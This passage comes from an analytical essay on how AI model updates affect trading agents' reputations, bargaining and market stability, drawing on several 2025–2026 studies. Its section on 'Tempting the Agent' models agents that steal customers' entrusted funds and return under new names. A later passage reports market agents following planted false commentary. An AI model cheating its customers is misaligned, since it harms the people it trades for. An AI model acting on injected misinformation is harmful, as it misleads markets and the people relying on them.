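The 50% in the bottom row comes from the uniform prior, which is probably too pessimistic for a commercial agent. If other agents on the new model succeed about 90% of the time, the buying agent could count that rate as ten deals' worth of evidence. Its estimate would then be 90% if it used none of the old evidence and 92.5% if it used a tenth of it.

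A single fraction is also a crude way to describe an update that probably changed either very little or a lot. The buying agent could instead estimate the chance that the update was harmless. If the supplier has announced eight earlier updates and all were harmless, adding one imaginary harmless update and one imaginary harmful one gives a 9/10 chance. The buying agent would then expect 94.1% reliability if the update was harmless and 50% if it was not, for a weighted average of 89.7%.

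This method responds quickly to new evidence. One failed deal would reduce the chance that the update was harmless from 90% to 51% and lower the estimated reliability to 64%. That may be an overreaction, since the old version also failed one time in twenty. But ten successes in a row after that failure would raise the chance that the update was harmless to 97%.

How much to discount an agent's old record should depend on what changed. In Affonso's games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had similar average cooperation rates, but GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less than GPT-4o Mini. A buying agent that knew what had changed could discount the record accordingly, but it relies on the supplier for that information.

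The discount should also depend on what the record measures. On-time delivery depends largely on the factory, which the update doesn't change, but whether "agreed in principle" means yes depends almost entirely on the model and its instructions. The chain could keep most of the delivery record and relearn what the agent's messages mean, but it couldn't separate the two if the record were a single star rating.

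### What the new version inherits

An update changes an agent less if the new model works from its predecessor's transcripts. Choi and colleagues found in experiments that models picked up habits this way, and they also measured how well the incoming models performed. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B scored nearly 50 points below the larger Qwen3.5-27B when each worked from its own history. When the smaller model took over the larger one's history, its score rose by about 35 points. A stronger model that took over from a weaker one generally performed worse than if it had handled everything itself.

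The gains and losses correlated strongly (0.93) with the gap in ability between the two models. The correlation was still 0.91 when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same pattern of earlier successes and failures. Two agents could therefore run the same version and have identical scorecards, yet perform differently because different models wrote their transcripts.

The order of the models also mattered. In one experiment, the two Qwen models took turns on the four blocks of each shopping sequence. On the last three blocks, sequences that started with the larger model scored 45.6% and those that started with the smaller one scored 23.5%, even though the larger model handled only one of those blocks in the first case and two in the second. Part of the advantage may have come from the earlier purchases themselves, because later ones had to be compatible with them.

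The chain has some reason to keep counting the old record if the supplier keeps full transcripts. But the new version's first successes then partly reflect its predecessor's work, and they may not last if the supplier shortens the history. When Qwen3.5-4B took over from a larger model, its average score across three kinds of task was 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with summaries. When the larger model took over from Qwen3.5-4B, summarising the history raised its score from 23.7% to 29.9%.

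A version number alone is a poor guide to how much to discount an agent's track record, since a supplier can also change performance by altering the agent's memory. It is uncertain how far this applies to trading agents, because the tasks had no counterparty and the models differed in size or developer, whereas an update usually replaces a model with its successor.

### Letting the record expire

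*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes that all earlier evidence should expire when an agent's version changes, which is a weight of zero in the table. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"). Buyers in these markets offer a price based on average quality, which is too low for sellers of the best products. Some of those sellers leave, so average quality falls and the price falls again.

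Agents can create the same problem because they can all advertise the same skill, however well they perform it. An agent card has no standard place to state how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports that figure or when the evidence expires. Mittal would add this information in a "trust layer" above A2A and MCP. An agent might claim a 91% success rate on a named benchmark, and the claim would apply to a particular model version and expire after 30 days. Buyers could check it with tasks whose answers they know, rely on a signed evaluation by an outside party, or consult a shared record of past results. After a version change, the agent would have to prove its success rate again.

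Mittal's model has reliable and unreliable agents. Let *g* be the benefit an agent gets if customers think it is reliable instead of unreliable. A reliable agent pays *c*<sub>H</sub> to pass a test, and an unreliable one pays an additional *c* to pass by faking competence. Customers can tell the two apart in equilibrium if and only if:

*c*<sub>H</sub> ≤ *g* and *c* > *g* − *c*<sub>H</sub>

The first condition makes the test worthwhile for a reliable agent, and the second makes it unprofitable for an unreliable one. If a good reputation is worth €1,000 and the test costs a reliable agent €200, faking must cost at least another €800. If reliable agents can pass for free, the second condition becomes *c* > *g*. Without a test, both kinds of agent make the same claims, and no agent has a reason to spend money on becoming reliable.

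Frequent updates make the first condition harder to meet if each one requires a new test. Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth €500 a month and the test costs a reliable agent €1,000. The test pays for itself if the version lasts at least two months. If the model changes every six weeks, a certificate brings in only about €750 before it expires, so even a reliable agent would skip the test. It would help to make tests cheaper or let certificates keep part of their value after an update, but a cheaper test is useful only if faking a pass still costs a lot.

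The threat of losing a reputation can also discourage false claims. Mittal puts the expected loss at roughly *pgd*/(1 − *d*), where *p* is the chance of being caught in each round, *g* is the benefit of passing as reliable, and *d* is the discount factor. If *p* is 20% and *d* is 0.9, the expected loss is 1.8*g*, which is more than the benefit. But the threat works only if the agent's identity persists and customers keep using its record.

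The paper is theoretical. Its simulation runs no language models, and Mittal chose the success rates of 55% and 92% himself. False claims largely disappear once *c* exceeds *g*, as the algebra predicts. The simulation can't show how much a real test would need to cost, or whether anyone could design one that unreliable agents can't pass cheaply.

### When a good reputation is worth spending

A good reputation can also tempt an agent to exploit its customers' trust. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies agents that can cheat customers and then return under a new name, particularly on public blockchains, where anyone can create an identity cheaply. A proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, gives each agent a lasting identifier that customers can attach ratings to, but the identifier need not be tied to an accountable person or company.

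In their model, an agent's reputation consists of its average score and the length of its record. Both attract business, and a high score attracts more when the record is long. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee or take part of the money customers have entrusted to it.

Suppose an agent handles €100,000 of orders a month for a 5% fee, can steal 40% of that volume, and would have to spend €5,000 to start again afterwards. Honest work brings in €5,000 this month, before the cost of providing the service, while cheating brings in €35,000 after the restart cost. With only €10,000 of orders, cheating would lose €1,000. The temptation to cheat therefore grows as the agent is trusted with more orders, and above about €14,300 a month, cheating is more profitable than honest work in the short run.

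Customers could also require a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. If tying up the money costs 2% of the deposit, the agent handling €100,000 would need to deposit about 31% of its order volume to remove the immediate gain from cheating. Gatta and colleagues point out that these deposits also make honest work more expensive.

These figures compare only one month's income. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, continued honest work is worth €50,000, which is enough to deter cheating if the agent would earn nothing under its new name. But if there is also a 15% chance each month that an update wipes out the agent's good record, so that it starts again from nothing, honest work is worth only about €21,000. An agent that was better off working honestly would then gain more by cheating before the next update.

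Gatta and colleagues distinguish between an agent that keeps its name after cheating and one that changes it. An agent that keeps its name gets a bad rating but also keeps its long record. If its score is 0.95 and new feedback has a weight of 10%, a rating of zero lowers the score only to 0.855. An agent that changes its name loses both its score and its long record, which is a stronger punishment. A silent update brings neither punishment, because the supplier keeps its whole reputation while changing the model that earned it.

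Name changes are already common in some trades. *Entrants' Reputation and Industry Dynamics* cites studies that found that about 8% of residential plumbing firms in Illinois changed names within one year, compared with about 0.5% of listed companies a year. In Vial and Zurita's model in *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (2013), firms that have done poorly leave the market, and some return under another name. New entrants in the model have the lowest reputation of any active firm, which makes a fresh start less attractive.

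If customers discard old evidence after every announced update, a deployer with bad ratings can get a fresh start without changing its agent's name. Customers could guard against this by discounting past successes but not past failures. For the supplier with 95 successes and five failures, counting a tenth of the successes and all the failures gives an estimate of 64%, compared with 87.5% if both are discounted equally. This would heavily penalize a supplier that had honestly announced an improvement.

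### Reasons to hide or delay an update

Even the milder discount gives suppliers a reason not to announce updates. Suppose the chain counts a tenth of the old record after an announced update and all of it after an unannounced one. The next table shows the chain's average estimate of the new version's success rate after 20 more deals, when the true rate is 98% or 80%.

| True success rate of the new version | Estimate if the supplier announces the update | Estimate if it keeps quiet |
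|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 91.8% |

Staying silent helps in both cases, but it helps the supplier with the worse version much more. The chain still can't treat silence as a warning sign, because a supplier that has changed nothing is also silent.

A supplier that doesn't want to hide an update may delay it instead. Suppose the chain pays in proportion to how reliable it thinks the agent is, and a new version would raise the success rate from 95% to 98%. After the supplier announces the update, the chain's estimate falls from 94% to 87.5% and takes about 21 deals to recover. The supplier needs about 59 deals to make up for the initial loss, or about 105 if the whole record expires. Even with one deal a day, a model that changes every six weeks would be replaced after 42 deals. The supplier would therefore earn more by keeping the older, less reliable version, and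 the chain would have to put up with its mistakes for longer.

A supplier loses less by announcing an update if it has a history of harmless, openly announced ones. After eight of these, another announcement lowers the reliability estimate that allows for a harmless update only from 94.1% to 89.7%, and ten successful deals bring it back to about 94.6%. A supplier that hides its updates can't build up this record. The first announcement lowers the estimate much more. With no earlier updates to go by, the same method gives a 50% chance that the change is harmless and an estimated reliability of 72%. If its competitors are keeping their updates quiet, a supplier has little reason to be the first to announce one.

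## Who gains when only one side's model changes?

Keeping quiet about an update protects the supplier's ratings, but the update can also change what the chain pays and what it gets. The chain may gain if the new model creates extra value, or lose if the model just takes a larger share of the existing value.

Suppose a pallet of packaging costs the supplier €100 to make and deliver, and the chain would pay up to €160 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. Economists call the €60 difference the joint gain, and the price determines how the two split it. Under the old model they settled on €130, so each gained €30.

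The supplier then updates its agent. The new model might simply bargain harder and push the price up to €145. Or it might ask a question the old one never asked and learn that the chain could take delivery on Tuesday instead of Monday. If that saves the supplier €20 in transport and costs the chain €4 in storage, the joint gain rises to €76. The table shows these outcomes and some combinations of them.

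| After the update | Price | Supplier's gain | Chain's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | €130 | €30 | €30 | €60 |
| Harder bargaining | €145 | €45 | €15 | €60 |
| Tuesday delivery, equal split | €118 | €38 | €38 | €76 |
| Tuesday delivery, old price | €130 | €50 | €26 | €76 |
| Tuesday delivery, harder bargaining | €145 | €65 | €11 | €76 |
| Harder bargaining, a quarter of talks fail | €145 | €34 | €11 | €45 |

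The chain loses €4 a pallet with Tuesday delivery at the old price, even though the update made the trade more efficient. In the last row, which averages over successful and failed negotiations, the update cuts the joint gain by a quarter, but the supplier still benefits. It would benefit as long as fewer than a third of its negotiations failed. A supplier that judged a new model only by its own profit would approve every update in the table.

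Agents may also enlarge the joint gain by making deals cheaper to arrange. *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a theoretical paper arguing that AI shopping will cut transaction costs to almost nothing. If better agents saved each company €5 of staff time per pallet, the joint gain would grow by €10 per pallet, whatever price the companies agreed on.

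Who benefits can depend on who owns the agent. A retailer or platform may provide the agent that shops for its customers. The theoretical paper compares this to a bowling alley renting out shoes. The owner then has an incentive to design the agent to favour the seller, so an update to the agent shopping for the buyer could raise the price the buyer pays.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the best evidence on what a stronger model is worth in a real market. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style, and the answers went into a system prompt for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings on Slack, haggled and closed deals, and nobody could step in once they had started.

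Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that people then met and swapped the goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants didn't know which market was real, or how the four differed, until they completed a survey.

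The next table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models performed equally well.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
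| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so each of the two price effects is about an eighth of that price. Both estimates are imprecise, since the 95% confidence intervals calculated from the p-values run from roughly $0.25 to $5.10 for sellers and from $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. A separate comparison of the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other found a difference of $3.64 in Opus's favour.

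Models were assigned at random in the mixed markets, but each agent chose whom to approach and when to settle. Anthropic warns that the estimated price effects might be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The raw averages need even more caution because they may partly reflect which items each kind of buyer bought. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, and this $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item.

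In the terms of the packaging example, the price effects are redistribution: a seller's extra $2.68 comes out of the buyer's pocket. The additional deals look more like joint gain, since a deal should benefit both sides, but Opus users may have made them at the expense of Haiku users who wanted the same items. The totals give no sign that stronger agents increased trade overall. The real all-Opus market had 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199, and two of those contained Haiku agents. (Fewer deals could still be better ones.)

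Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 is fair and each end is unfair to one party. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

That is weak evidence that the difference was invisible. An average of 4 can include deals that were unfair in either direction, and with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. A sizeable minority did prefer what the weaker agent had got them. The chain's managers would have more information than these participants, because they buy the same packaging every month and can compare prices.

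In the experiment, instructions did not appear to make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay significantly less. Participants chose their own instructions, so this part wasn't randomised, and Anthropic notes that the result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. A chain that was outbargained after an update might gain little from adding a line to the system prompt telling its agent to be tougher.

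*Project Deal* compares a large and a small model of the same generation, not an old and a new version, and no agent changed models partway through. The agents also had no shared past to exploit or protect. Moving from one version of Opus to the next might change prices much less. In Affonso's games, cooperation rates differed more between Haiku and Opus than between successive versions of Opus. Anthropic says its findings resemble those of Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues (2025), who also studied how model size affects negotiation.

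### Selling to an agent that changes its taste

An update to a buyer's model can also hurt a seller, even if no one negotiates, because the new model may prefer other products.

Researchers have tested this in a mock online shop. A buying agent sees a screenshot of eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. It is told to choose one for a typical customer with no special requirements. Between trials the researchers shuffle the positions and, in some experiments, change the prices, ratings, review counts and labels at random. They can then measure how much each feature affects the agent's choice, separately from the quality of the product.

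Models from different companies responded very differently to the same features. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving from the second row to the first offset a price increase of more than 100% with Claude Sonnet 4, but only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

During the research, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers gave the new version the same products with the same descriptions and prices. The most popular brands of office lamp and toilet paper changed, and a fitness watch and a washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of market share. A product's odds of selection in the top row were about 7% lower than in the bottom row with the old version, and about 80% higher with the new one. A seller that paid for a place in the top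 row would have gained nothing from it before the update and a great deal afterwards.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also seems to have changed while keeping the same name. When the researchers repeated their tests in late September 2025, seven or eight weeks after the first round, its preference for the top row had grown significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant drift. The repeat tests can't show whether Google had altered the model, the serving set-up or neither.

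Newer versions were generally better at finding the cheapest product. When all eight products were identical except that one cost 1% less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper one 64% of the time, Sonnet 3.7 missed it 21% of the time and Sonnet 4 almost never did. But when the only difference was that one product's rating was 0.1 higher, the three versions chose it 43%, 93% and 71% of the time, in that order. A seller with slightly better reviews than its rivals would have gained a lot from the first update and then lost part of that gain in the second, without changing what it sold.

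Sellers can tune their listings to a particular model, but model updates make that investment riskier. In one test, GPT-4.1 rewrote the title of a mousepad after seeing how well all eight mousepads sold to buyers running on GPT-4.1. The mousepad's market share with those buyers rose by 21.8 percentage points. The same title gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, too little to distinguish from chance. This rewrite was unusually successful, since three quarters of the combinations of product category and buying model showed no significant change.

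Suppose a seller gets that result in a market with 1,000 orders a month, makes €4 on each sale and pays €500 for the rewrite. If the buyers' agents use GPT-4.1, the seller gains €872 a month and recovers the €500 in under three weeks. If those agents all switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the first day, the seller would gain about €80 a month and need more than six months to recover the €500, by which time the buyers might well have changed models again. These two models come from different providers, though, and a tuned title may carry over better between versions of the same model.

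It isn't clear whether shoppers gained from any of these changes. An agent that picks the cheaper of two identical staplers saves its owner money, at the expense of the seller with the higher price. But the customers in the mock shop had no stated preferences, so when the most frequently chosen toilet paper changed from one brand to another, there was no way to judge which choice was better for them. The newest models tested date from 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which take longer to choose.

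### Reading the other side's limit

A new model can also gain an advantage by working out the most its counterparty would pay. If the supplier's agent could tell that the chain's limit was €160, it could hold out for a price just below that, and the chain would keep almost none of the joint gain.

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested how much a buying agent reveals about the most its customer would pay. The agent shopped for wireless headphones in conversations of up to four turns with a seller's agent. In half of the conversations, its instructions described a customer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants strong noise cancellation, but gave no price limit. In the other half, they gave a budget between $50 and $500 and told the agent to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the customer's limit.

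The estimates rose by about $100 for every $100 increase in the customer's intended limit when the buyer worked from a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. The average error was $48 with the description and $92 with the secret budget. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle or finances from the conversations barely helped, since the estimates still rose by $93 per $100. The buyer had revealed its limit through the questions it asked and the trade-offs it considered.

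A supplier could therefore pay for a model that reads such signs better and charge the chain more, even if the chain changed nothing. Alavi and Nozari didn't test this directly, because they compared kinds of instruction rather than stronger and weaker models, and the estimates didn't affect prices.

Their explanation also implies that an upgrade could harm its own user. They argue that the more faithfully an agent represents its customer, the more its behaviour reveals about that customer. If the chain moved its buying agent to a model that followed the company's description more closely, the agent might choose packaging better but also make it more obvious that the chain must avoid running out.

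### Is a better agent just competition?

Companies have always been free to get better at negotiating. If the supplier hired a better salesperson or trained its staff to negotiate, few people would think it owed the chain a warning or a discount. The chain can ask other suppliers for quotes, upgrade its own agent or refuse the price. On this view, an update that raises the price from €130 to €145 is ordinary competition, and protecting the chain from it would mainly help companies that don't bother to improve.

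This argument works well for a market like *Project Deal*, where the participants had no earlier agreements and an agent could walk away from any offer. It is less convincing when one side has already made commitments based on how the other side's old agent behaved.

Suppose the chain has signed a one-year contract at €130 a pallet. The contract lets the supplier's agent choose any delivery date within 14 days, which the chain accepted because the agent always chose six days under its old model. Each extra day costs the chain €3 a pallet in additional stock and saves the supplier €1. Under the new model, the agent chooses eleven days. Without breaking the contract or bargaining, the supplier raises its gain from €30 to €35 a pallet, while the chain's gain falls from €30 to €15, so the joint gain drops by €10.

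The chain agreed to pay €130 a pallet, expecting delivery in six days. It would have needed a price of €115 to do as well with eleven-day delivery, and it would have wanted €3 off every pallet if it had seen a one in five chance of such a change over the whole contract. It asked for neither reduction because seven months of records gave it no reason to expect delivery times to change, so the price doesn't compensate it for that risk.

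A defender of the competition argument could reply that the chain should have written six days into the contract, since human staff change too and a contract doesn't lapse when a helpful account manager leaves. But the chain would normally notice a new account manager by the different name, and could check whether the old understandings still held. Writing every useful habit of an agent into a contract would also be expensive, even if the chain knew which habits it relied on.

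Buyers could instead ask every supplier for a discount to cover the risk of updates. Suppliers whose updates are harmless would then pay for other suppliers' harmful ones, much as sellers of good products pay for bad ones in a market for lemons.

How far the reply holds depends on which options the chain has given up. If the chain orders month by month and still has a second supplier, it can respond to a worse quote by switching, and loses little more than the time that takes. But a chain that has closed its other account and has ten months left on its contract has to accept the new model's delivery times until the contract ends.

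## What happens when many agents change at the same time?

A second supplier helps the chain only while that supplier still quotes six days. If both suppliers' agents run on the same model, an update could lead both to quote eleven days on the same morning. The chain might take the second quote as confirmation that packaging is scarce.

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes (correlated error), and when that model is updated, their behaviour also changes at the same time (a correlated shift). Either can happen without the other. For example, a thousand agents could make unrelated mistakes in their daily quotes and still all start adding extra time to their delivery estimates on the same night. Nearly all the experiments so far have studied shared models rather than updates, so they provide much more evidence about correlated error than about correlated shifts.

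### Errors that don't cancel out

Suppose *N* agents each estimate how much packaging a region's restaurants will need next month. Each estimate has variance *s*², and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is:

*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and the variance approaches zero as more agents join. If *r* is positive, the variance never falls below *rs*², however many agents there are. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is about 14 times what it would be with independent agents. If a single estimate is typically off by 10%, the average of 1,000 independent estimates is off by about 0.3%, but the average of 1,000 correlated ones is off by about 4.5%, roughly the same as the average of five independent estimates.

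*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher correlations. Copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was correct, and the market price combined their bets. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. Increasing the number of agents from five to 40 made no clear difference.

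The correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model, across four model families, and 0.40 between models from different families. Some of this correlation must come from the questions, which are about popular misconceptions, because models trained on similar text tend to repeat the same ones.

An update can also change the correlation between copies. Begin and colleagues compared Tulu 3, an open model, before and after its developers trained it to prefer some answers over others. In the 70-billion-parameter version, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1%. A provider could therefore release a version that gives better answers on its own but whose extra copies add less to a group. Comparing these two stages is closer to studying an update than comparing different companies' models would be, although both stages belong to a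 single round of training.

### A market of similar traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that improving individual models can make a whole market less stable. In their simulation, language models trade a single asset for 100 rounds alongside "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. Each model receives the current price and a noisy estimate of the true value. Net buying raises the price, and net selling lowers it.

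The main measure is tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. Each run used copies of a single language model. In an ordinary market, tracking error fell steadily as the copies replaced noise traders, so having many similar traders helped. When only the copies were left, tracking error was about 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for any given gap between price and value.

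The result reversed when the traders all received the same false information. In another experiment, every model read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of true value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. Tracking error rose with the share of traders that were language models, and reached five to seven times the baseline when they were the only traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were false.

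The figure of five to seven times therefore comes from a market in which everyone read the same false commentary and the models mostly followed it. It doesn't measure the harm that sharing a model ordinarily causes.

Ross and colleagues also claim that adding providers would not remove the main cause of the problem. They base this on a separate test in which seven models responded to 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and value could explain, then compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. More capable models were more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model.

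That test is too small to support the claim. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three pairs from the same company. The 21 pairs aren't independent observations, because each model appears in six of them. The remainder of each decision also includes reactions to price trends and analysts' views, to which two good traders might sensibly react alike. The simulated markets never mixed models from different providers, so they can't show whether a mixture would have tracked the true value better.

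No trader's model changed during a simulation. If capability makes models more alike, successive updates could raise the correlation between agents, even when different companies make their models. A comparison of seven models at one time can't establish that.

### A shift on a single night

Suppose 40% of the agents in a market run on a model whose cooperation rate falls from 50% to 6%, roughly the difference between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini in Affonso's games. Market-wide cooperation immediately falls by 17.6 percentage points (0.4 × 44). The drop would be the same in a larger market if 40% of its agents ran on that model.

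The other 60% of agents may not carry on as before. Suppose one of them meets a new partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier. The partner either plays the harsher strategy, which cooperates until the first defection, or always defects. Against the first kind of partner, steady cooperation is worth (4*d* − 2)/(1 − *d*) points more than defecting, where *d* is the discount factor. Against the second kind, it costs 1 point. If *q* is the chance of meeting the first kind, cooperating is worthwhile when:

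*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/(3*d* − 1)

A 6% chance is enough when *d* is 0.9, but the chance has to be at least 50% when *d* is 0.6. A patient agent would therefore keep cooperating after a fall of 17.6 points, but an impatient one might stop.

Each agent that stops cooperating makes cooperation less attractive for the rest. Suppose the other 60% of agents cooperate 70% of the time, which puts the market-wide cooperation rate at 62% before the update. Suppose also that the chance of a new partner reciprocating equals the market-wide rate. The 60% fall into six equal groups, which stop cooperating when the market-wide rate drops below 45%, 40%, 35%, 30%, 25% and 20%. (These thresholds correspond to discount factors between about 0.62 and 0.75.) When a group stops, its cooperation rate drops from 70% to 10%, which lowers the market-wide rate by another 6 percentage points.

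The update lowers the market-wide rate to 44.4%, just below the first threshold. The first group stops and the rate falls to 38.4%, so the second group stops, and so on until all six have stopped and the rate is 8.4%. If the new version had cooperated 8% of the time instead of 6%, the rate would have fallen only to 45.2% and no other agent would have stopped.

The thresholds are invented, and they are close enough together that each group sets off the next. Real agents also learn about the market only through their own deals, so a collapse would take longer and might stop partway. Even so, a deployer couldn't predict the outcome from the size of the update alone.

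*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp threshold with commercially available models. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a disaster may destroy everything the players have kept. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each put in almost exactly 2 units a round and always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

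Qwen usually paid 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118, just short of the target. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to pay slightly more than their share and could absorb the same shortfall. Six copies of Qwen, all with the same habit, reached the target in only 2% of their games. The groups were all fixed mixtures of models from different companies, and no player's model changed during a game. A market with some slack, like the Claude groups, might survive an update that would ruin a more finely balanced one.

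In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat a bad update as a shock that hits every agent built on the same model. They measure the risk by the average cost in the worst cases. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of costing every company that uses the model €100,000. The expected cost is €1,000 per company, but the average cost in the worst 5% of cases is €20,000 per company, whether ten companies share the model or 10,000.

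They also allow agents to respond to one another. If each agent passes on a fraction *λ* of the average change it sees in the others, the total change is the direct change divided by 1 − *λ*. If *λ* is one half, a direct fall of 17.6 points would become a total fall of 35.2. This process is smoother than the collapse above, where nothing happened until the market crossed a threshold.

Nagaraj and Lee's most surprising result is that agents can create a common risk even if each runs on a different model. Suppose agents copy each other more under pressure, so that *λ* rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.6 in a crisis. The same individual mistakes then do twice as much harm on average, because the harm is divided by 1 − *λ*, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Although their models differ, the agents all face the same crisis. Nagaraj and Lee suggest splitting agents into groups that face separate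 conditions, which would help if such conditions exist. Their parameters are illustrative, and they leave estimating real ones to others.

There is some field evidence about simultaneous shocks, but it comes from outages rather than updates. *AIDA* (2026) matches 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers with trading on the Ethereum blockchain. During outages, traders deployed less new code, but the trading programs already running carried on as before. An update might also affect agents at different times, since agents running programs that the old model wrote would change later than the rest.

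### When it helps to be alike

Similar agents can find it easier to work together, for example when a supplier's agent and a haulier's agent each have to name a collection time without consulting the other. But similarity is a disadvantage when ten chains' agents each have to choose a slot at the same loading dock, because they are likely to choose the same one.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested both situations with 16 language models and 301 people. Each participant answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another participant, and some for giving a different answer. Each model answered every question 50 times under each condition. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

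| | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 9% | 4% |

The models' answers were much more alike than people's, even when the models had no reason to match. Their answers also changed with the reward. When any positive number would do, only 5.8% of their answers were the number 1, but this rose to 78.8% when they had to match. They were less successful when they had to differ, and two copies still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time.

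The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 92% or 93% of the time under all three conditions, so the reward made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself less often when it earned a reward for matching (79%) than when it had no reason to match (89%). An update could therefore change how well agents coordinate without making them more or less cooperative.

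A deployer can reduce clashes without changing models. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. Telling a model that it faced a copy of itself made little difference on average, though it helped models without extended reasoning avoid each other's answers.

The models in the experiment didn't change while it ran, but the results suggest why two partners might want to update together. Suppose the chain's and the supplier's agents run on the same model. If only the supplier updates, the agents will be on different models and may agree less often. If both update on the same night, they will probably still agree with each other, though perhaps on a different answer.

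The haulier's agent would then have a different understanding from both of them. Suppose all three agents understand "the usual day" as Monday, and after the joint update the chain's and supplier's agents take it to mean the first working day of the week. Because these two still agree, neither notices the change. On the first Monday that is a public holiday, the haulier's lorry arrives to find the gate locked, and the two updated agents confirm to each other that the haulier made the mistake.

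### Would more providers help?

Two studies of provider diversity made different comparisons and got results that look contradictory. Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with agents on different models, and found that mixing models lowered the correlation between errors. Ross and colleagues compared different models from the same company with models from different companies, and found no significant effect of sharing a provider. They never compared two copies of the same model. The two findings could both be right if the main benefit comes from using different models, even when the same company made them.

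Even so, mixing models reduces correlated error only to a limited extent. At the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, replacing a very large crowd of copies with an equally large crowd of models that are all different would reduce the spread of the average by just under a quarter. In their market, giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, was nearly as effective, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy.

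Adding providers should help much more against correlated shifts, because an update to one company's model doesn't change another's. Suppose ten models each have 10% of the market. If one model's cooperation rate drops from 50% to 6%, market-wide cooperation falls by 4.4 points instead of 17.6. In the earlier example, four models would have to get worse at the same time before the first group stopped cooperating.

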